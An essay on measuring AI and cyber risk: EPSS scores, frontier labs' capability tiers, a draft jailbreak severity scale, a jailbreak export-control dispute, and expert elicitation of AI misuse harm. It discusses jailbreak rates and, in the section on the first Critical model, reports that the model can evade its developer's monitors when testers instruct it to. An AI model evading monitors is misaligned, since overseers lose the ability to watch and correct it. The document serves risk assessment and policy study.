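EPSS scores can still be informative despite this result. The agents attacked small applications that other agents had built around the vulnerable software for the study, which left out flaws in memory handling, a large and difficult class. Most of the failures came from building the applications. Of the 603 applications, 424 worked, and the attacking agents triggered the flaw in 409 of those, which left little variation for a score to predict. EPSS also forecasts what attackers choose to do, and they may keep ignoring an easily exploited flaw in a program that almost nobody uses. Still, the result suggests that technical difficulty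 will protect fewer of the low-scored flaws than it used to.

The number of flaws is rising too. The CVE entries in the two groups that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied averaged about 138 a day in 2025 and 181 a day in early 2026. A team that can patch only a fixed number of flaws therefore has to choose a smaller share of them, and it needs a better ranking to keep the same coverage.

According to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, some security leaders consider EPSS essential for handling the volume of bugs, while others think it relies on lagging data and is already obsolete. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* welcomes Anthropic's endorsement but points out that a global score takes no account of what a company runs, which systems an attacker can reach or what protections are in place. This limitation is real,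 though Empirical Security has an interest in stressing it because it sells models that include this information.

There is little evidence from after April 2026. Empirical Security's comparison of versions 4 and 5, on data from May 4, shows that the ranking hadn't collapsed, at least on the developers' own records. The outside tests all used scores from before version 5. Martinuz and Ceravolo's count of KEV listings for early 2026 runs to late October, well into the period that Anthropic was worried about, but includes only 11 listings. Nobody can repeat their test on version 5 before January 2027, because the first flaws published after its release need 30 days to get their scores and another 180 for CISA to list them.

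## How dangerous AI capabilities and jailbreaks are rated today

EPSS is a useful model for AI evaluation only if today's ratings of AI capabilities leave out likelihood, as CVSS scores do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that defines levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic has also had a draft scale for rating jailbreaks since July 2026.

### The developers' capability levels

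OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each kind has two tiers. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the framework's earlier Low and Medium tiers because they played no part in how it ran the process.

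In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

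If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which capabilities to track. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability and identify how it could lead to the harm. None of the criteria concerns the probability of harm, which fits what Koessler and colleagues observed about AI companies in 2024.

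Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reserves its Critical Capability Levels for the threats that need the company's strictest governance and safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). On April 17, 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels below them. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level gets an assessment and proportionate safeguards before its risks become critical. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.

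Anthropic has moved furthest from tiers. Versions 2.x of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of required safeguards. Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards sufficed, or if it had passed a threshold and the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

Over two years, however, Anthropic became less certain about when a model had crossed a threshold, according to the news article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced published Risk Reports. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July 8, consists mainly of a safety roadmap and rules for these reports, including outside review, and covers the ASLs only in an appendix. A risk report has to address likelihood in some form, but it can do so without giving a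 number.

The companies' labels aren't comparable. Critical is the upper of OpenAI's two tiers, while at Google DeepMind it is the main threshold. A model that one company rates Critical may therefore be less capable than a model that another rates High. CVSS has many faults, but all vendors use the same formula to calculate its scores.

### Ability, harm and likelihood in one threshold

The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons illustrates how OpenAI treats likelihood. The first four rows of this table quote the threshold, and the last two OpenAI's description of the associated risk.

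| Wording | What it concerns |
| --- | --- |
| "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Ability: the model has to add something |
| "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | Ability: the point of comparison |
| "'novice' actors" | Ability: whom the model can help |
| "create known biological or chemical threats" | Harm: its kind, but not its size |
| "Significantly increased likelihood and frequency" | Likelihood: a rise of unstated size |
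| "biological or chemical terror events by non-state actors" | Harm: the kind of event |

A model reaches High by meeting the conditions in the first four rows. OpenAI has the threshold because of the increase in likelihood, but evaluators can apply it without estimating that increase.

The description of the risk also can't serve as a forecast, because it gives no starting rate or period and describes the size of the increase only as "significantly". A forecast, with invented numbers, would be something like "releasing this model raises the chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people in the next year from 0.1% to 0.3%". People could then argue about the 0.3% and compare the cost of safeguards with the deaths they would prevent.

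OpenAI's High tier measures uplift over a fixed 2021 baseline, not marginal risk today, so a new model can be rated High even if free models already give novices the same help. A separate rule covers marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

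### From test results to a tier

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can add expert testing, laboratory studies or evaluations by outside organisations. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then weighs all the evidence, with no formula for turning scores into a tier. It recommends what to do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

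The tests are meant to find the most an attacker could get out of a model. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, lists the intention not to underestimate capabilities as a common feature of developers' policies. CVSS analysts make similarly pessimistic assumptions when they score the reasonable worst case.

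*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a more mechanical method. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, have the model attempt each one several times, and plot its success rate at each difficulty level. They then pick a success rate, such as 10%, and report the difficulty at which the model's curve crosses it.

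Suppose a model succeeds in 95% of attempts at difficulty 1, 70% at difficulty 2, 25% at difficulty 3 and 4% at difficulty 4. If straight lines connect these points, the success rate falls to 10% at a difficulty of about 3.7, which is the model's capability level. With a cut-off of 50%, the level would be about 2.4. Irregular concedes that a single number loses information but argues that decision-makers often need one.

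These percentages are the probability that the model completes a test task, not the probability of an attack. To relate the two, Irregular adds a threat model, which specifies the combinations of capabilities that a given attack requires. For example, a model that can only write targeted phishing emails can't attack a large company's network on its own. If it can also exploit flaws and move between machines, even at a basic level, the risk is very different. Some researchers go further and use benchmark results to estimate a probability for each step of an attack.

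The wording of a threshold can also be disputed. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cybersecurity threshold vague and objects that it requires automation, though a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, raises a more basic difficulty. It warns that a capability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later, since people keep finding new flaws and fixing old ones.

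### The first Critical model

Astra was the first model that OpenAI treated as if it might have Critical capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

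After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the main evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

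The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but these examples cover only a few. Generalizing from a few systems to many took judgment, which seems reasonable given how strong the results were.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after the first announcement. By then OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and added monitoring. The company concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, and it judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

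OpenAI acted on August 7 because it was uncertain whether the model had the capability. This differs from uncertainty about whether someone will use the capability to cause harm. A company could be 99% sure that a model is Critical and still think an attack unlikely, perhaps because few people have both access and a motive.

The published safeguard results don't give the likelihood of harm either. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made five would get past the refusals at least once 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). But real attempts aren't independent, and attackers also have to get past filters and account monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. An estimate of the probability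 of harm would have to account for all of this, plus the number of attackers and what they could do with the answers.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular use. Some older safety-critical industries require one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges as models become more capable.

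OpenAI introduced safety cases into its process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Similarly, Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to approve a documented safety case before a broad release, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies.

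A tier describes what a model can do, whereas a safety case also covers the safeguards and how people will use the model, so it has to address likelihood. OpenAI was already doing some of this in 2025, when its framework required a report on the safeguards for each High or Critical model, including an assessment of the remaining risk. The framework also commits OpenAI to evaluating the "likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" once safeguards are in place.

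OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't attach a number to this standard. An aircraft maker has to show that it meets a numerical target, such as the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures. Without a comparable risk threshold, two reviewers could read the same AI safety case, agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

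### The export-control dispute

The capability tiers apply to whole models, so they were of little help in June 2026, when the US government had to decide how dangerous one jailbreak of Fable 5 was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the dispute. The Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. The government had never before used these powers on an AI model.

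Anthropic and the administration described the jailbreak in ways that were hard to compare. Anthropic called it potentially narrow and complained that it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", which concerns the source's reliability, not the jailbreak's severity. After the report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, as Resilient Cyber recounts, and the US government's AI testing center confirmed the result.

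Governments will again have to decide whether to restrict a model over a jailbreak, because nobody expects developers to eliminate jailbreaks. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find one that worked on many kinds of request to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A government that treated every such discovery as an emergency would constantly be restricting models, so governments need a way to tell which jailbreaks are serious.

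### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after access to Fable 5 resumed. A rater using the scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the rater judges | What lowers or raises the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
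| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | The score is higher when the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A secret held by a trusted reporter scores 0, and a public technique gets full marks |

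The first and third axes concern different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a novice. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models someone needs to use the jailbreak. For example, a jailbreak could produce expert-level attacks but take a prompting specialist weeks to reproduce.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (Informational). Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level, up to CJS-4 (Critical). The rater may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, that it becomes worse in combination with others, and that it has already revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

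Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can offset low scores on others. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other three axes, while another scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others. Both total 7 and start at the same severity level, although the first barely helps an attacker and the second provides expert-level help. The rater could raise the second jailbreak's level, but only by judgment.

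In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 would have had a capability gain above zero, so all four axes would have counted. The jailbreak would have scored 0 for breadth if it worked on nothing else, but Anthropic would let a rater raise the level for a serious, unknown flaw like Log4Shell.

Today the same jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero. Scoring would stop there, and it would be rated CJS-0 even if it were public and anyone could use it. The ban on lowering a level therefore applies only to the rater's judgment, and the level can still fall when someone rescores the jailbreak with new facts.

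A rating of CJS-0 means only that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing extra. The vulnerability itself can still be harmful, because attackers can keep exploiting an old flaw on unpatched machines.

The moving baseline favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If other models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic's tests indicated, the jailbreak that led to the export controls would have scored very low for capability gain. The principle is still sound, since banning one model does little good if attackers can switch to another. But whoever chooses the comparison tools can largely determine the score, so a developer shouldn't choose them alone.

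### Rival scales

Ben Hayum of CNAS proposes that the government use a different set of axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agentic tasks, how dangerous the resulting output is, and how many people could obtain the technique. Under the proposal, US agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. This would solve much of the problem of developers rating jailbreaks of their own products.

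## Estimating the probability of AI harm from expert judgment

Neither Anthropic's jailbreak scale nor Hayum's proposal gives the probability that someone will use a jailbreak to cause harm. The developers of EPSS could calculate probabilities from millions of recorded attacks, but nobody has a comparable record of AI misuse. The main alternative is expert elicitation, a structured process in which specialists give numerical estimates and state how uncertain they are. Nuclear regulators use it for accidents that happen too rarely for past records to give a reliable estimate.

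SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has experts estimate each part of a cyberattack and then multiplies the results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists directly for the probability of a deadly human-caused epidemic.

### Multiplying four factors

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's method. They define the risk from one type of attack as the damage to expect from it in a year:

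annual risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers first estimate these factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI, relying on past attacks where they can. This is the baseline. They then estimate the factors again for attackers who have an AI model of a given ability. Here is a calculation with invented numbers:

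| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Probability of success | 4% | 5% | 1.25 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million | 3 |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage triples because the increases multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor's share of the increase is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 3. The extra attempts account for 43%, the extra groups and the higher success rate for 20% each, and the greater damage for 17%.

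The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete several steps. If the steps have probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50% and 40%, the attack has a 4% chance of success. Each figure is the chance of completing a step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps are related.

SaferAI uses benchmark tasks to describe how capable the AI is. Its researchers show experts a task and ask how likely the attacker would be to succeed if this were the hardest task the AI could do. They repeat the question with harder tasks to get a curve that relates benchmark results to risk, including for AI models that don't exist yet.

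For each question, each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss one another's answers and reasons, and answer again on their own. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement.

The researchers turn each expert's numbers into a probability distribution for each factor, then combine the experts' answers in a computer simulation. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get a total. Using one expert per draw avoids mixing a pessimist's answers with an optimist's. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a distribution of totals, which shows, for example, the probability that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year.

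Murray and colleagues argue that numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a forecast implies that damage will increase tenfold and the damage doesn't change, part of the forecast was wrong.

### A pilot on one step

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, first tried the approach on one step of one attack. In their scenario, criminals get into an S&P 500 company with a targeted email and then have to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at the malware step without AI.

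The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and gave cybersecurity experts 15 minutes on each in an online workshop.

The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the AI models of the time, and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. If AI changed nothing else about the attack, the expected damage would rise by 20–40% in the first case and 60–160% in the second.

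These estimates are thin evidence. The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two participants who had misread the question, and the remaining participants disagreed widely. The experts were also told to assume that the criminals had full access to the AI model's capabilities, so the estimates leave out the effect of safeguards.

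### Nine types of cyberattack

In December 2025, SaferAI published a much larger attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It presents risk models for nine types of attack, from amateurs redirecting invoices by email to a leading state's best hackers stealing missile designs. The others include ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power utilities.

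The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. Even this scenario required each expert to make up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and reasons for each estimate. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used answers from a language model.

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of late 2025 posed more risk than attackers without it. The risk was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the researchers' two benchmarks. None of the four factors consistently explained the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

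Murray and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations and don't recommend using the exact values for decisions. They think the comparisons between scenarios may be useful for setting priorities. They published the numbers so that other experts could point to the specific ones they dispute.

### The ransomware estimate

In the scenario the human experts estimated, a gang of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, often a published one that the company hasn't patched, which is the kind of flaw EPSS scores. It then copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

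The researchers put together the baseline from industry reports, police cases and their own judgment, and an outside expert reviewed it.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

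The average ransom is low because it includes the 70% of victims who pay nothing. The probability of success is 6.4%, the product of nine steps with probabilities between 50% and 90%. The annual damage is therefore:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million

Several of these inputs are guesses built on other guesses. Murray and colleagues got their figure of ten gangs by starting with an estimated 700 partners of ransomware suppliers. They assumed that about a third were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those went after companies like these, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. They called the evidence on how many gangs both steal and encrypt "rather unclear".

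The estimated number of attempts is no more certain. The researchers estimated 150 a year from the time an attack takes, 350 from reports of past attacks and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated, and settled on 200. The figure of 350 came from evidence that one criminal carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a gang of ten. But 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate would give a gang only about 13 successes a year. With 35 successes, the annual damage would be $280 million.

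Multiplying all the low values gives damage of about $29,000 a year, and multiplying all the high values gives about $16 billion. Neither is a realistic bound, because every factor would have to be extreme at once. In a simulation this rarely happens, so the range is narrower. The paper gives these simulated ranges for attackers with AI, using the language model's estimates:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most common value | 95th percentile |
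| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the AI of late 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The baseline of $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, which can be far below such a product. For instance, the most common simulated success rate with AI is 1.6%, although the average success rate rose above the baseline. The similar dollar figures therefore don't show that AI made no difference, so Murray and colleagues compare averages instead.

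The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the damage were much higher than the language model's, in places more than ten times as high. The experts also thought very bad outcomes were more likely. The average of the totals simulated from their estimates was higher than at least three quarters of those totals, because a minority were enormous.

Some experts thought AI would bring new gangs into ransomware by doing the technical work. Others replied that the main barrier is getting accepted by a ransomware supplier, one of which asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could also save gangs a lot of time in finding flaws and writing exploits, but gangs might not want to attack more often if doing so attracted the police.

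The link between the benchmarks and the attack is probably the weakest part of the estimate. Besides Cybench, the researchers used BountyBench, a collection of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked its tasks from 1 to 47 by difficulty, with help from a language model. The best AI agent they knew of had found five of the flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had done only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones.

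The researchers used Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, to estimate how AI affects ransom payments, although neither benchmark tests negotiation. They concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

They also assumed that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, because jailbreaks were still common. They suggested adding a factor for the probability of getting access once safeguards improve. In the invented example above, if attackers had a 25% chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected damage would be 0.75 × $20 million + 0.25 × $60 million, or $30 million a year instead of $60 million. A jailbreak that raised the chance from 25% to 50% would add $10 million a year, which is one way to put a dollar value on the jailbreak.

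### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than nine people have time to make. SaferAI therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both humans and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The five simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because one language model wrote all their answers. If so, their agreement makes the result look more certain than it is.

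In some answers, the estimated help fell as the tasks got harder. These answers were inconsistent, because the prompt explained that an AI able to do a hard task could also do all the easier ones, and so should help at least as much.

AI appeared to reduce risk in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's rationale for these estimates was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, with less room for very large values, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty, which may have lowered the estimates in the other scenarios too.

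Human experts made mistakes as well. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower than it for attackers with AI, and another gave the same answer for every task in a series. A language model that matched the human answers perfectly would reproduce such mistakes. To find out whether a model gives good probabilities, researchers have to test it on questions with known answers, as SaferAI suggests.

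### Many narrow questions or one broad one

A more basic objection is that splitting the question into four factors may make the answer worse. Researchers could instead give the experts a full description of a new AI model and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts could then use everything they know about the model, not just which benchmark tasks it can do, and allow for effects that the factors leave out.

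Many of these effects come from people changing their behaviour. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more gangs will try it and each will try it more often. If the damage is bad enough, companies will spend more on defence and governments will step in. Attackers may run out of easy targets, and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software. SaferAI's calculation includes an estimate of how AI changes the number of attacks, but that estimate doesn't vary with profits or defences. Murray and colleagues left out the defenders' response because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Since some of these effects raise the damage and others lower it, it's unclear whether the totals are too high or too low.

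Multiplying averages also gives the wrong result if the factors are correlated. The invented baseline above had 20 groups that averaged 50 attempts a year with a 4% success rate. Suppose half of the groups make 90 attempts a year with a 7% success rate, and the other half make 10 attempts with a 1% success rate. The averages are still 50 attempts and 4%, but the groups now average 3.2 successes a year instead of 2, which raises the expected damage from $20 million to $32 million. Researchers could model such correlations, but they would have to ask the experts for even more numbers that are hard to estimate.

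SaferAI's researchers defend the narrow questions partly because experts told them that such questions are easier to think about, and because some elicitation studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that breaking a question down gives better estimates. They also argue that experts who answer a broad question may be imagining different things. The pilot supports this worry, since two participants misread even a narrow question. Finally, defenders need to know which step of an attack AI helps most, and a single total can't show this.

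Another argument for the method is that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, but this is a poor argument. If experts agree on every factor but would give very different totals, they disagree about the formula. Using only their narrow answers hides that disagreement, because the organizers choose the formula.

The old studies also don't establish whether breaking down a question helps with AI. It helps most when people understand how the parts fit together, as engineers do with a reactor, but in cybercrime experts still dispute this. SaferAI's researchers accept that multiplying the answers may lose whatever the narrow questions gain, and that treating behaviour as fixed is a serious weakness. They would like to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to check the narrow ones, but they haven't yet had the time or money. Until someone does this, the breakdown is more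 useful for finding where experts disagree than for producing an overall estimate.

### The probability of a human-caused epidemic

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broad question about biology. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the study.

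Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability, or that governments and companies had adopted various safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
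| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

By a rough calculation from these answers, raising the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% × 100,000). In the influenza scenario, the safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk.

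The participants were poor at predicting AI's progress. Most didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them.

That result should have changed the baseline. Someone who gives the epidemic a 0.3% chance overall, and a 1.5% chance if AI passes the test, can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% × 1.5% is 0.3%. Once AI passes, this person should raise the overall forecast to 1.5%. The medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough check, but it shows how much the baseline depended on a wrong prediction about AI.

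The institute surveyed a new group later in 2025, after o3's result. Their median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. Because the groups differed, this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that what forecasters say they would think if AI could do something is an unreliable guide to what they think once it can. They may decide that the test was less important than they had supposed.

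### Testing forecasters on questions that resolve

Nobody has tested whether any of these probabilities are calibrated. Even waiting ten years wouldn't help much with the epidemic forecast, because the chance of seeing no such epidemic in that time is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and still 86% if it is 1.5%.

SaferAI partially checked its ransomware baseline. The inputs imply that the ten gangs, with about 100 members in total, collect about $20 million in ransoms a year. The researchers assumed that some 3,000 people do this kind of work worldwide, which at the same rate gives about $600 million. A company that traces cryptocurrency payments put the total for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the baseline, and the check doesn't cover the effect of AI.

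Another option is to test the same people on questions that will soon have answers. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The participants estimated the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. They also predicted the results of a laboratory trial that was still under way.

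This was the trial with 153 novices that found no significant benefit from mid-2025 AI models. Participants had eight weeks to complete three tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI. Forecasters predicted how many in each group would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
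| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, did worst, although the groups were small and their differences could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the overall error. The actual success rates correspond to about five people without AI and four with it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, as the median forecaster predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among about 77 people would have been roughly one in a million.

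AI may still have helped somewhat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the report on the trial, estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also probably got further through the intermediate steps. The forecasters were wrong about how many novices would finish, but the trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help them.

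AI did well on a virology test sooner than participants in the first biology survey predicted, and it helped novices in a laboratory less than participants in the second predicted. Because these errors were in opposite directions, raising or lowering all the forecasts by a fixed amount would not correct them.

Parry and colleagues also checked whether better forecasters saw less danger. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and informative. The median outbreak probability among the best fifth was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. That difference is small given how much the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. Asking the broad question directly avoids SaferAI's formula, but the estimates are still uncertain, and the answers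 alone don't explain why forecasters differ so much.

Three months later, the researchers told the forecasters the results of the trial and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so some of the agreement may come from copying the group.

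It makes sense that the outbreak forecasts moved so little, because an outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they can get the materials and how often laboratories have accidents. A trial with novices doesn't measure any of these, so someone can predict laboratory trials well and still be badly wrong about outbreaks. Good scores on short-term questions are a reason to prefer one forecaster to another, but they can't show that a forecast of 0.2% is right.

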